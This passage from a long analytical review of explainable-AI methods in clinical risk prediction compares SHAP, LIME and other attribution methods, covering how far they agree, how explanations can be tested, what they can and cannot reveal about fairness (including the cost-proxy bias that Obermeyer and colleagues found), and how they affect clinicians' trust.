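Agreement falls steeply partly because the test is strict. Explanations agree on the top three only if they name exactly the same three inputs, so sharing two of the three counts as a failure. Many inputs are also near-duplicates. If one explanation lists the latest oxygen saturation and another lists the lowest, a doctor would learn much the same from both, but the test counts them as a mismatch. When Brankovic and colleagues counted all summaries of one vital sign as the same input, agreement on the top input was 82%, lower than without merging. Merging can only raise agreement on the same cases, so the two figures probably cover different cases.

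A bigger problem is that these percentages combine differences between explanation methods with differences between models. Two of the explanations describe the neural network and one describes the trees, and two models may use different features to make the same prediction. Only the comparison between SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition on the network measures explanation disagreement as defined above.

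The rankings for all patients together allow a rough separation of differences between explanation methods from differences between models. In the first training run for deterioration, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition gave the network the same top five inputs in a different order. SHAP's top five for the trees included four of those inputs. The regression's five largest coefficients included only two, length of stay and oxygen saturation. For readmission, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition agreed on three of the network's top five inputs.

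*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a companion study by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, supports this. It covered the same adult wards but used a convolutional network, which builds new features from the inputs. SHAP on the trees and deep Taylor decomposition on the network shared only two of their top five inputs, compared with four in the other study. The methods and the trees' top five were the same in both studies, so the change of network probably accounts for much of the difference. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because deep Taylor decomposition also gave the least consistent rankings when the team retrained the same kind of network.

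The direction of an input's effect was more consistent for inputs at the top of the list than for those further down. For deterioration, SHAP gave the leading input the same sign in the trees and the network 99% of the time, but across all inputs the figure was 58%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Disagreement about the sign of an input that hardly affects the prediction is unlikely to matter much, but software that displays a long list of inputs will include some with conflicting signs.

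### Diabetes and hepatitis C

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, ranked the 12 inputs of a diabetes model by SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The paper gives the highest rank correlation between any two methods as 0.11 in its introduction but 0.24 in its abstract and results. The lower figure seems to be correct, because the published ranks give correlations of 0.11 for SHAP and LIME, −0.45 for SHAP and permutation importance, and −0.30 for LIME and permutation importance (which the paper reports as +0.15). These values also fit the p-values printed beside the paper's correlations.

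The three rankings are comparable in that they all describe patients as a group, with LIME averaged over 150 of them. But permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when an input is shuffled, which LIME and SHAP do not measure. The data make the rankings even harder to compare. Kishore and Navaneethan merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a telephone survey, which had no blood tests, and filled in the missing values with the median. About 72% of the blood glucose values are therefore identical, so shuffling them barely changes the column. Blood glucose ranks third by LIME, sixth by SHAP and eleventh by permutation importance.

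Self-reported high blood pressure ranks first by SHAP, eighth by LIME and last by permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute its high SHAP rank to interactions with high cholesterol and diagnosed hypertension. The interaction with diagnosed hypertension is hard to believe, because the diagnosis comes from the clinical records and the self-report from the survey, so no patient has real values for both.

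Twelve inputs are also too few for a precise estimate. By the paper's calculation, a correlation would have to exceed 0.576 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and none does. The study shows that the three rankings differ on this unusual dataset, but not that SHAP and LIME are unrelated in general.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports more agreement. Using data from 615 people, it compares the top five inputs by SHAP and LIME for each of five models and four classes (healthy donors, hepatitis, fibrosis and cirrhosis). Across these 20 comparisons, the two lists shared between one and four inputs, averaging 3.35. The models had 12 inputs, so two lists of five chosen at random would share about two.

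Each SHAP list is an average over 50 people and all four classes, while each LIME list explains one class for one typical patient. The paper calls the comparison a practical heuristic, but this mismatch probably makes the methods look less consistent than they are. For cirrhosis, LIME's top five inputs included albumin, a protein that the liver makes, for both the random forest and one of the boosted-tree models. Albumin is missing from the overall SHAP lists for those models, so it counted as a disagreement. But when the same study calculated SHAP values for cirrhosis alone, albumin was among the top three inputs for both models.

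The logistic regression had the lowest average overlap, 2.5 out of 5, and the random forest the highest, 4. The order would probably be reversed if LIME's straight-line approximation were the main cause of disagreement, because a logistic regression is much closer to a straight line. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of eye-movement signals, also compared local LIME explanations with global SHAP rankings. Its correlations ranged from 0.24 for a single decision tree to 0.83 for a random forest. Low agreement between a local explanation and a global ranking may mean only that one patient differs from the average.

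### Why explanations of one prediction differ

Even a fair comparison of two methods on one patient and one model can produce different lists. The causes call for different responses:

| Cause | Example | Would more computing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | SHAP divides up a risk, and Anchors finds a rule that is enough for an alert | No |
| Different reference groups | One explanation compares the patient with a healthy person, the other with the average inpatient | No |
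| Different neighbourhoods | One LIME user chooses a narrow kernel, another a wide one | No |
| Sampling noise | Two runs of LIME simulate different patients | Yes |
| Correlated inputs | Credit for low blood pressure goes to the systolic reading, the mean or both | No |

With the first three causes, both explanations can be correct, as they were when the ward patient's long stay changed rank depending on the reference group. Calling these cases "disagreement" is a little misleading, because the two explanations describe different aspects of the same model.

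Sampling noise is ordinary error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much grouping numerical inputs into ranges changed explanations. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data, so anyone comparing single runs could have mistaken noise for an effect. With three ranges, SHAP values shifted by about 5% of the total, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking. The top of the ranking did not change for either method. A sensible first step in any comparison is therefore to run each method twice. If two LIME runs differ as much as LIME and SHAP do, the comparison has not shown a difference between the methods.

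Correlated inputs are the hardest case, because the methods disagree partly about how the model works and partly about which of several related inputs to name. An explanation can misstate which of two pressure readings the model uses and still point a doctor to the right problem. Brankovic and colleagues left out Krishna's position-by-position measure on the advice of a clinical colleague, because vital signs depend on one another and their exact positions in a list therefore mean little. Adding up the shares of related inputs before comparing two lists would remove much of this disagreement. But a developer checking whether the model depends on a faulty sensor would still need to know which reading it uses.

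### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Two models can also predict equally well for different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The small decision tree used earlier as a surrogate for the ward model makes all the same alert decisions but doesn't use length of stay. Any faithful explanation of the tree will therefore attribute none of its prediction to the long stay, whereas the ward model's risk estimate depends heavily on it.

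*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured this effect on 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, kept the cases that all five put in the same category (68% on average), and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models. In 35% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of comparisons, at least one of the top three inputs differed.

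The gap probably arises because a logistic regression can't represent interactions, such as the extra danger of low oxygen together with fast breathing, and has to spread that danger over the separate inputs. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true pattern contains interactions, no amount of data will close the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain. The study counted two models as equivalent if they gave the same yes-or-no answer, so one might put a patient's risk at 51% and the other at 99%. Some difference in their explanations is to be expected. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP, which has sampling error, for the regression, so some of the gap could come from the explanation software rather than the models. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME making all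 models look more linear, which may be true, but the gap could also have shrunk because every model was explained with the same software.

Thackshanaramana regards a second experiment as the central one. Two boosted-tree models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave explanations that correlated at exactly 1.000, while explanations from boosted trees and logistic regression correlated at only 0.37. But the boosted-tree software makes no random choices at its default settings, which the study used. Changing the seed almost certainly produced the same model again, so the perfect score doesn't show how much retraining on slightly different patients would change the explanations. Explanations from neural networks, which do start from random values, correlated with one another at only 0.55.

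The hepatitis C study found the same pattern with higher figures. The SHAP rankings of its three tree-based models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with one another, and at 0.62 to 0.64 with the logistic regression's ranking. These rankings are global, and averaging over patients removes many individual differences. All five models ranked the liver enzyme AST first.

A hospital that has already chosen its model needs explanations only of that model. Differences between models matter more to a researcher who wants to use explanations to learn about the disease. If an input ranks first in one accurate model and eighth in another, its importance depends at least as much on the model as on the disease.

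### Testing an explanation against recorded triggers

Agreement between methods matters more because there is no good way to tell whether an explanation is correct. Brankovic and colleagues tried an unusually direct test. The adult hospital's alert system recorded which measurement set off each red flag: blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation, breathing rate or one of two measures of consciousness and sedation. For each correctly predicted alert, they checked whether the explanation's top input was the measurement that later triggered it. Any summary of that measurement counted as a match, such as its lowest value or slope.

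Many explanations had no chance of matching, because their top input was administrative, usually the length of stay, and a long stay cannot trigger a red flag. Brankovic and colleagues reported the results with and without these cases:

| Explanation | Matches, all cases | Cases led by an administrative input | Matches, remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, boosted trees | 48% | 37% | 76% |
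| SHAP, neural network | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Deep Taylor, neural network | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The last column is the first divided by the share of cases that remain (48/63 for the trees), and it reproduces the 75–80% that the paper reports. The whole improvement comes from dropping cases that could not match. Brankovic and colleagues call the higher figures clinically relevant and the explanations "potentially reliable and actionable", but their description holds only when the top input is a vital sign. A nurse using the tree model would see all of its explanations, and the top input would point to the coming trigger in fewer than half. However, she could easily spot the unhelpful explanations that begin with length of stay.

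The reported 84% agreement is also inconsistent with the figures for the excluded cases. If the trees' explanation began with an administrative input for 37% of patients and the deep Taylor explanation did so for only 2.7%, their top inputs must have differed for at least 34% of patients and matched for at most 66%. The 84% must therefore describe a different set of patients, perhaps one without the administrative cases.

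Even 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often each measurement triggered an alert. If low oxygen had triggered half of the alerts, naming it as the explanation every time would have matched 50% of the time, which is better than SHAP on the trees. The test also leaves out false alarms, because they have no trigger to match. Most of eCARTv5's warnings were false alarms, so a test like this one would miss most of the explanations a nurse saw.

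More fundamentally, the test compares explanations with the trigger, which is a fact about the patient, while faithfulness concerns the model. If the tree model based a prediction mainly on length of stay, an explanation that put length of stay first would be faithful but marked wrong. SHAP matched 48% of triggers on one model and 69% on the other, which may reflect how the two models work more than how well SHAP explains them. The benchmark is best read as a measure of how useful the explanations are for anticipating trouble, which few other studies have measured on real patients.

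### Simulated data and removed inputs

Simulated data offer a firmer answer because the researcher decides what drives the outcome, although the model may learn something else. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) simulated three inputs that determined the outcome and seven redundant ones that carried the same information. A random forest can predict well from the redundant inputs, and a faithful explanation would then name those instead of the true drivers. The researchers therefore scored each explanation against both the true drivers and the model's own ranking of its inputs. LIME's scores changed with its kernel width, and the researchers suspect that a wide kernel misses how sharply the model's predictions curve near the patient.

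Most simulations also give each input the same importance for everyone. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes this in several earlier designs for tabular data. On the ward, the effect of low oxygen depends on breathing, so scoring explanations against a single "true" importance would count correct local explanations as wrong.

Someone also has to choose the true values against which explanations are scored. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) used simulated datasets whose creators had stated only the order of the four inputs, so the researchers assigned values such as 4, 2, 1 and 0 to match that order. On three such datasets, LIME scored 0.99, 0.00 and 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match, while SHAP scored 0.22, 0.32 and 0.14. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore make LIME look either nearly perfect or worthless.

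A third kind of test needs no known drivers. The researcher removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls, on the theory that a better explanation produces a faster fall. On the ward model, the result depends on when one stops:

| Inputs made normal | LIME, narrow (oxygen, then breathing) | SHAP, healthy reference (long stay, then oxygen) |
|---|---|---|
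| None | 70% | 70% |
| First | 35% | 45% |
| First two | 30% | 10% |
| All three | 5% | 5% |

LIME looks better after one feature is removed, and SHAP looks much better after two. Both explanations are correct answers to different questions. The narrow LIME fit describes single changes to this patient, so it was bound to do better when only one feature was removed. Removal tests also need replacement values, so they can create impossible patients, just like the methods they are meant to evaluate.

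One response is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the data and retrain the model, so that it never has to handle a patient unlike those it learned from. Krishna and colleagues point out that this "remove and retrain" test is unavailable to people who can't retrain the model, which would include most hospitals that buy one. The test can also mislead when inputs are correlated. The earlier model, for example, uses mean blood pressure and ignores the systolic reading. In a group where the two are always low together, a correct explanation names the mean pressure. After that input is removed, the retrained model uses the systolic pressure instead and predicts equally well, which wrongly suggests that the mean pressure never mattered. This happens because the test measures what information the data contain, and does so with a different model from the one being explained.

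There are many imperfect tests of explanation methods, so a method's reputation can depend on which test its supporters chose. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a benchmark of 17 explanation methods on 20 measures, in which the measures conflicted and made the rankings of methods unreliable.

### When two methods agree and are both wrong

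Agreement between methods is not a substitute for direct tests, even though those tests are difficult. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME ranked the same three inputs highest: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. The paper concludes that these are "indisputably the core predictors", whatever the method of explanation. All three are medically plausible, but agreement between two methods doesn't establish that they are the core predictors.

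One reason is that SHAP and LIME can make the same mistake. Suppose a model uses two inputs, low systolic pressure and low mean pressure. Among real patients, either both are low or neither is. The model has learned sensible predictions for those two groups, but its output for the other two combinations is arbitrary:

| Systolic pressure | Mean pressure | Predicted risk | Do such patients exist? |
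|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% | Yes |
| Low | Low | 25% | Yes |
| Low | Normal | 60% | No |
| Normal | Low | 5% | No |

For a patient with both pressures low, SHAP with marginal removal and a healthy reference gives +37.5 points to the systolic pressure and −17.5 to the mean. LIME gives the same numbers when it weights all four combinations equally, and a narrower neighbourhood still gives the mean pressure a negative coefficient. The two methods agree on the inputs, their signs and their order. However, the model treats a low mean pressure as protective only in its predictions for patients who cannot exist, and a doctor reading these explanations might conclude that it does so in general.

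Agreement can also mislead when both methods describe the model correctly. SHAP with a healthy reference and LIME with a wide neighbourhood both attribute 20 points to the ward patient's low oxygen, but correcting the oxygen would never lower anyone's predicted risk by that much. Two faithful explanations of the asthma model would agree that asthma lowers risk.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose two methods each identify the correct trigger for 75% of patients, with five equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right for 56.25% of patients and both give the same wrong answer for 1.25%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 75% of the time.

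Most of the methods people compare are related. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP identified the same ten top inputs for a credit risk model. The researchers attributed this to the versions' shared way of calculating Shapley values. LIME shared six of the ten inputs. Counting the SHAP versions as independent evidence would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

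Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that rewards this agreement as well as accuracy, and lets the developer set how much disagreement to allow. The resulting model might be simpler and easier to explain, but a high agreement score would be partly a product of the training, so the explanations need some other check.

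The Australian data give a rough idea of how often the methods share an error. Among patients whose explanations began with a vital sign, the least accurate of the three explanations matched the trigger for 75%, so all three can have been right together for at most 75%. If the 82% agreement on the leading vital sign applies to these same patients, then for at least 7% of them the three explanations agreed on a vital sign that did not trigger the alert.

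## What explanations can and cannot show about fairness

The claim that explanations make a clinical risk model fairer can refer to any of three problems. The model may use a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, or another input that stands in for one. Its errors may affect some groups of patients more than others. The explanations themselves may be better for some groups than for others.

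A model's use of a protected characteristic, such as sex, does not show whether its errors are equal across groups. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) note in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* that models of heart disease risk often predict better when they include sex, because men and women have different patterns of disease. They also cite a sleep apnoea model in which adding age and sex improved overall accuracy but increased errors for older women and younger men.

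Feature attribution mainly provides evidence about which inputs a model uses. Checking whether the model's errors differ between patient groups requires records of what happened to patients in each group. Checking whether the explanations are equally good for every group requires comparing them with the model's behaviour separately for each group, which can be done without patient outcomes.

Mesinovic and colleagues report the view that explainability lets people detect and correct bias, and infer that an explainable model would reduce bias or at least expose it. This is plausible when the bias lies in how the model uses its inputs, but even then an explanation can miss it.

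### Why a zero for ethnicity settles little

In a hypothetical hospital, 90% of patients in ethnic group B live in the east of the city, compared with 10% of those in group A. A risk model predicts a 20% risk for patients who live in the east and 10% for everyone else. The average predicted risk is therefore much higher for group B (19%) than for group A (11%), even though ethnicity has no effect on any prediction.

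For a group B patient who lives in the east, there are 5 points to explain, because the predicted risk is 20% and the average for all patients is 15%. The two rules for removing an input divide them differently:

| Rule | Ethnicity | District |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional removal | 2 | 3 |

Marginal removal correctly shows that the model doesn't use ethnicity. Conditional removal gives ethnicity a share because knowing that a patient belongs to group B raises the expected prediction from 15% to 19%. That share would be misleading as a description of how the model calculates risk, but here it is a useful hint that district carries information about ethnicity.

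Neither result shows whether the model is unfair. If a factory in the east pollutes the air and makes residents ill, removing district from the model's inputs would make it underestimate their risk. But if the records show more illness there only because a clinic tests more people, keeping district would make the model wrongly predict a higher risk for them than for people elsewhere.

Developers can look for stand-ins more directly by trying to predict each patient's group from the model's other inputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, did this for four datasets, including intensive care records from MIMIC, a public database of American hospital patients. In all four, the other inputs predicted race or sex much better than chance.

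Removing every stand-in for race or sex can be impractical. In a dataset of law students, Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the inputs that individually carried no information about race, and every model then gave the same prediction for everyone. In the intensive care data, however, models using ten inputs that predicted sex barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.54) could still predict death with an AUROC above 0.7.

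A developer can also build a model so that its explanations conceal its bias.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

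The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who had the same scores:

| Comparison at equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost, and its scores corresponded to roughly the same cost for Black and white patients. But the health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, distrust and doctors' bias could all contribute to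 the difference in cost.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Post-hoc explanations would probably not have revealed this fault. Suppose a much simpler model predicts a cost of $2,000 for each chronic condition and $500 for each clinic visit in the past year:

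| | Share for conditions | Share for visits | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with 4 conditions and 4 visits | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Patient with 3 conditions and 8 visits | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

These are the correct Shapley values when the reference patient has no conditions or visits. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, since both illness and frequent visits suggest a need for care. The problem appears only when someone compares the two patients and notices that the sicker one has no higher priority. (The example resembles the real data in one respect. Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than White patients, 1.90 against 1.20 on average, but fewer outpatient visits.)

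Other methods would have had the same difficulty. A surrogate fitted to the scores would have reproduced the fault, and could have matched the scores perfectly for both groups. A counterfactual that changed only the patient's race would have left the score the same, because race was not an input. Lundberg and colleagues' method of dividing a model's error among its inputs would have measured error in predicting cost, and that error differed little between the groups. The method could have helped only if someone had supplied a measure of health and used it to calculate the error.

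Showing people several kinds of explanation would not have solved this problem either, because every explanation of the commercial algorithm would have explained a prediction of cost. There is good reason to use more than one style when the problem lies in how a model uses its inputs. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers and found that different styles could be better at exposing different fairness problems.

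Mesinovic and colleagues could reply that they use "explainable" more broadly, to include how developers collect the data and define the problem. Explainability in that sense did help, since Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause only because they knew what the algorithm predicted. However, they learned this from the algorithm's design, whereas SHAP and LIME take the outcome as given.

The remedy also came from changing the outcome that the model predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients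 had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%.

### Making errors more equal

When the outcome is sensible, developers can measure how often the model is wrong in each group and try to reduce the difference. This changes the model, so the explanations may change too. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested interpretability and fairness together on a single clinical task, using MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC database. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Anderson and Visweswaran examined how SHAP rankings change after developers make a model fairer.

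They used three datasets: urinary infections in young children, major bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and criminal reoffending. They measured fairness by equalised odds, which requires a model to detect the same proportion of true cases and raise false alarms at the same rate in each group. The score is the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates, so 0 is best.

On the infection data, the four models initially scored between 0.294 and 0.536, which means their errors were very unequal between Black children and the rest. Training the models under a fairness constraint lowered the scores to between 0.033 and 0.159. But the neural network's score fell because it missed nearly every infection in both groups, which made its errors almost equal but left it of no use to a doctor. Its published detection rate fell from 52.9% to 1.45%, which is consistent with a drop from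 73 to 2 of 138 infections.

Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that making a model fairer can significantly change its SHAP rankings, sometimes in different ways for different racial groups. We would expect some change between different models. The size of the change is uncertain, partly because they treat a correlation that is not statistically significant as evidence that the rankings differ. The infection data have only seven inputs, so even a correlation of 0.7, which indicates fairly similar rankings, would not be statistically significant.

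The bleeding results need more caution. The logistic regression's published accuracy, precision and detection rate are consistent with each other only if about half of the 15,959 test cases had a bleed. In the original cohort, 2.3% of 24,468 patients did, or about 560 people. The test data therefore probably included copied or artificial cases. If some were copies of patients in the training data, that would help explain the other three models' almost perfect scores and would also make their apparent fairness unreliable.

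Anderson and Visweswaran suggest that clinicians who are used to the old explanations may distrust the new ones. That is a reason to tell clinicians that the model has changed, but it would hardly justify keeping a model with more unequal errors.

### When explanations are better for some patients

Suppose a surrogate makes the same alert decision as the risk model for 873 of 900 majority patients (97%) and 77 of 100 minority patients (77%). Its overall agreement of 95% looks good, but nearly half of the 50 mismatches are in the minority group, which makes up only a tenth of the patients.

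A gap like this can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose all 50 mismatches are alerts that the surrogate misses:

| | Majority patients | Minority patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alerts for | 117 of 900 (13%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 points |
| The surrogate alerts for | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | None |

Anyone who judged the model by its surrogate would conclude that the model alerts for both groups equally often. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a surrogate misstates the difference in alert rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting missed alerts as negative and extra alerts as positive. Here those averages are −3 and −23 points, so the surrogate is wrong by 20 points. If missed and extra alerts cancelled out within each group, the surrogate would show the difference correctly, even if its fidelity were much lower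 for minority patients.

Two studies from 2022 showed that such gaps occur with real data. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of four explanation methods on income, law school, intensive care and reoffending records. The largest gap was for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average.

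The gaps in the intensive care data were much smaller. LIME's fidelity differed between men and women by 1.1 to 1.4 points when the researchers measured it by agreement on who would die. The largest gap was 8.1 points, for a decision tree that imitated a logistic regression. For that result, the researchers measured fidelity by AUROC, which compares how the two models rank patients. The logistic regression predicted death at nearly the same rate for both sexes, so a surrogate can be less faithful for one sex even when the оriginal model's predicted death rates are similar.

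SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every input, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. They reproduce it perfectly for every patient in every group, whether or not the individual values are useful. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as software does when it shows only the top few.

Training the surrogates differently helped only sometimes. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME got wrong reduced the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting a decision tree mostly did not help, and it widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care data. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so developers have to measure fidelity for every group.

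Cornelis and colleagues report that a study by Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, applied several measures of quality beyond fidelity to various explanation methods and found that quality can differ between demographic groups. They also describe one of the study's scenarios, in which a medical model relies on a misleading input. Explanations for men reveal this, and doctors override the bad predictions. Explanations for women show clinically sensible inputs, so doctors trust the same kind of error and misdiagnose more women. The scenario illustrates how unequal explanations could cause harm, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

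*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Each method showed significant and sizeable gender differences in 49% to 60% of the combinations of metric, model and dataset. These percentages depend heavily on which datasets and metrics the researchers choose.

Cornelis and colleagues provide the most relevant clinical results. They predicted whether intensive care patients in MIMIC-III would stay longer than three days, and compared a model without age and race with one that included them. They judged the explanations with a removal test, counting how often the prediction changed without the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest, so a higher count is better. Adding age and race had these effects, in percentage points:

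| Group | Patients | Change in error rate | Change in how often removal alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | −0.4 | +4.9 |
| Non-White, over 45 | 3,052 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-White, 18–45 | 696 | +2.2 | +5.6 |

For younger non-White patients, the predictions got worse while the explanations apparently improved, and the reverse was true for older White patients. Better predictions for a group therefore don't guarantee better explanations.

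However, these differences may be due to chance. Cornelis and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, any test for a benefit of 0.2 points in every group would be wrong at least 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. By their formula, lowering that error rate to 25% would take at least 400,000 patients in each of the four groups. Even for a benefit of two points, it would take about 4,000, and there were only 696 younger non-White patients. So if a hospital finds no significant difference between small groups, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

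Another measure of quality is stability. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) slightly altered each person's inputs and measured how much the explanation changed, for groups defined by combinations such as race and sex. They used data on income, credit and reoffending rather than health. On the income data, one fairness method reduced the largest difference in positive predictions between groups from 0.305 to 0.064, but increased their measure of unequal stability from 0.0012 to 0.0043. This increase is tiny on a stability scale that runs from 0 to 1.

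Some software now uses language models to turn attributions into text, which can introduce further differences between groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined such text from five language models on four datasets and found that groups differed in how faithful the text was, which inputs it mentioned and how positive it sounded. Withholding protected characteristics from the language model could remove the differences in tone and choice of inputs, but not those in faithfulness, because the errors came from particular input values that were more common in some groups. The two most expensive models made so few mistakes that they showed no differences in faithfulness, but differences in tone and choice of inputs remained even in the best models.

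Explanations can be equally good for two groups of patients and still differ between them. If low oxygen is more common in one group of ward patients, its average SHAP value will be higher there, even if the model treats any two patients with the same readings alike. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* also makes the point that average attributions can differ between groups when the model is fair. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that equal attributions are necessary but not sufficient for all groups to be equally able to understand and act on explanations. If "equal attributions" means equal average attributions, "necessary" seems too strong, because groups with different illnesses need different explanations.

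### Claims that need outcomes for each group

A hospital can check some fairness claims before it knows what happened to any patient. Others need outcomes:

| Claim | What a hospital needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model does not use ethnicity directly | The model |
| No other input stands in for ethnicity | The inputs and each patient's ethnicity |
| A surrogate matches the model equally well in every group | Both sets of predictions, and ethnicity |
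| The model alerts for the same proportion of each group | The predictions and ethnicity |
| The model misses the same proportion of deteriorations in each group | The predictions, ethnicity and **outcomes** |
| A predicted risk of 20% is equally accurate in every group | The predictions, ethnicity and **outcomes** |
| Patients with the same score are equally ill | The scores, ethnicity and **a separate measure of health** |

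No explanation, or combination of explanations, can replace the data in the last three rows. The claims in those rows are about whether a model's predictions match what happens to patients, and explanations show only how the model makes those predictions.

Nearly every row also requires the patient's ethnicity. If a hospital doesn't want the model to use ethnicity, it is safer to leave it out of the model's inputs but keep it in the records for testing. A hospital that deletes it from the records can no longer check for unequal errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in an algorithm that ignored race only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

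The last row matters whenever the recorded outcome depends on care. For example, eCARTv5's outcome includes transfers to intensive care, which depend partly on staff decisions. If staff were slower to transfer patients from one group than equally ill patients from another, a model could be well calibrated for transfers in both groups and still underestimate how ill patients in the first group were. Comparing the vital signs or laboratory results of patients from each group with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood pressure and blood sugar, could reveal this.

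Fairness is hard to measure in small groups, even with the right outcome. If 5 of 100 minority patients deteriorate, missing two of them instead of one lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60%. A hospital may therefore need several years of records, or data from other hospitals, to tell whether its model works equally well for minority patients.

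## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

Mesinovic and colleagues recommend combining explanation methods to improve trust and fairness. Testing the claim about trust requires studying clinicians, and researchers have measured four different outcomes.

Stated trust is the trust clinicians report in a questionnaire or interview. Acceptance is how far they move towards the model's advice. Decision accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. The fourth outcome, appropriate reliance, is following the model when, and only when, it is right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so a clinician who reports little trust in a model may still follow it.

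Higher acceptance can go with worse decisions. Suppose a model gives yes/no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them:

| | Doctor who always follows | Doctor who follows selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Acceptance | 100% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 85% |

If an explanation led the second doctor to behave like the first, acceptance would rise by 25 points and the doctor would make five more wrong decisions. With yes/no advice, accuracy and appropriate reliance are equal. They can differ when there are many possible answers, because a doctor who correctly rejects the model's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

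### Advice on blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured acceptance and stated trust among 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about a written case, saw a computer system's advice, and decided again. Each clinician saw advice in three formats: the result only, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation.

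The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first decision − final decision) / (first decision − advice)

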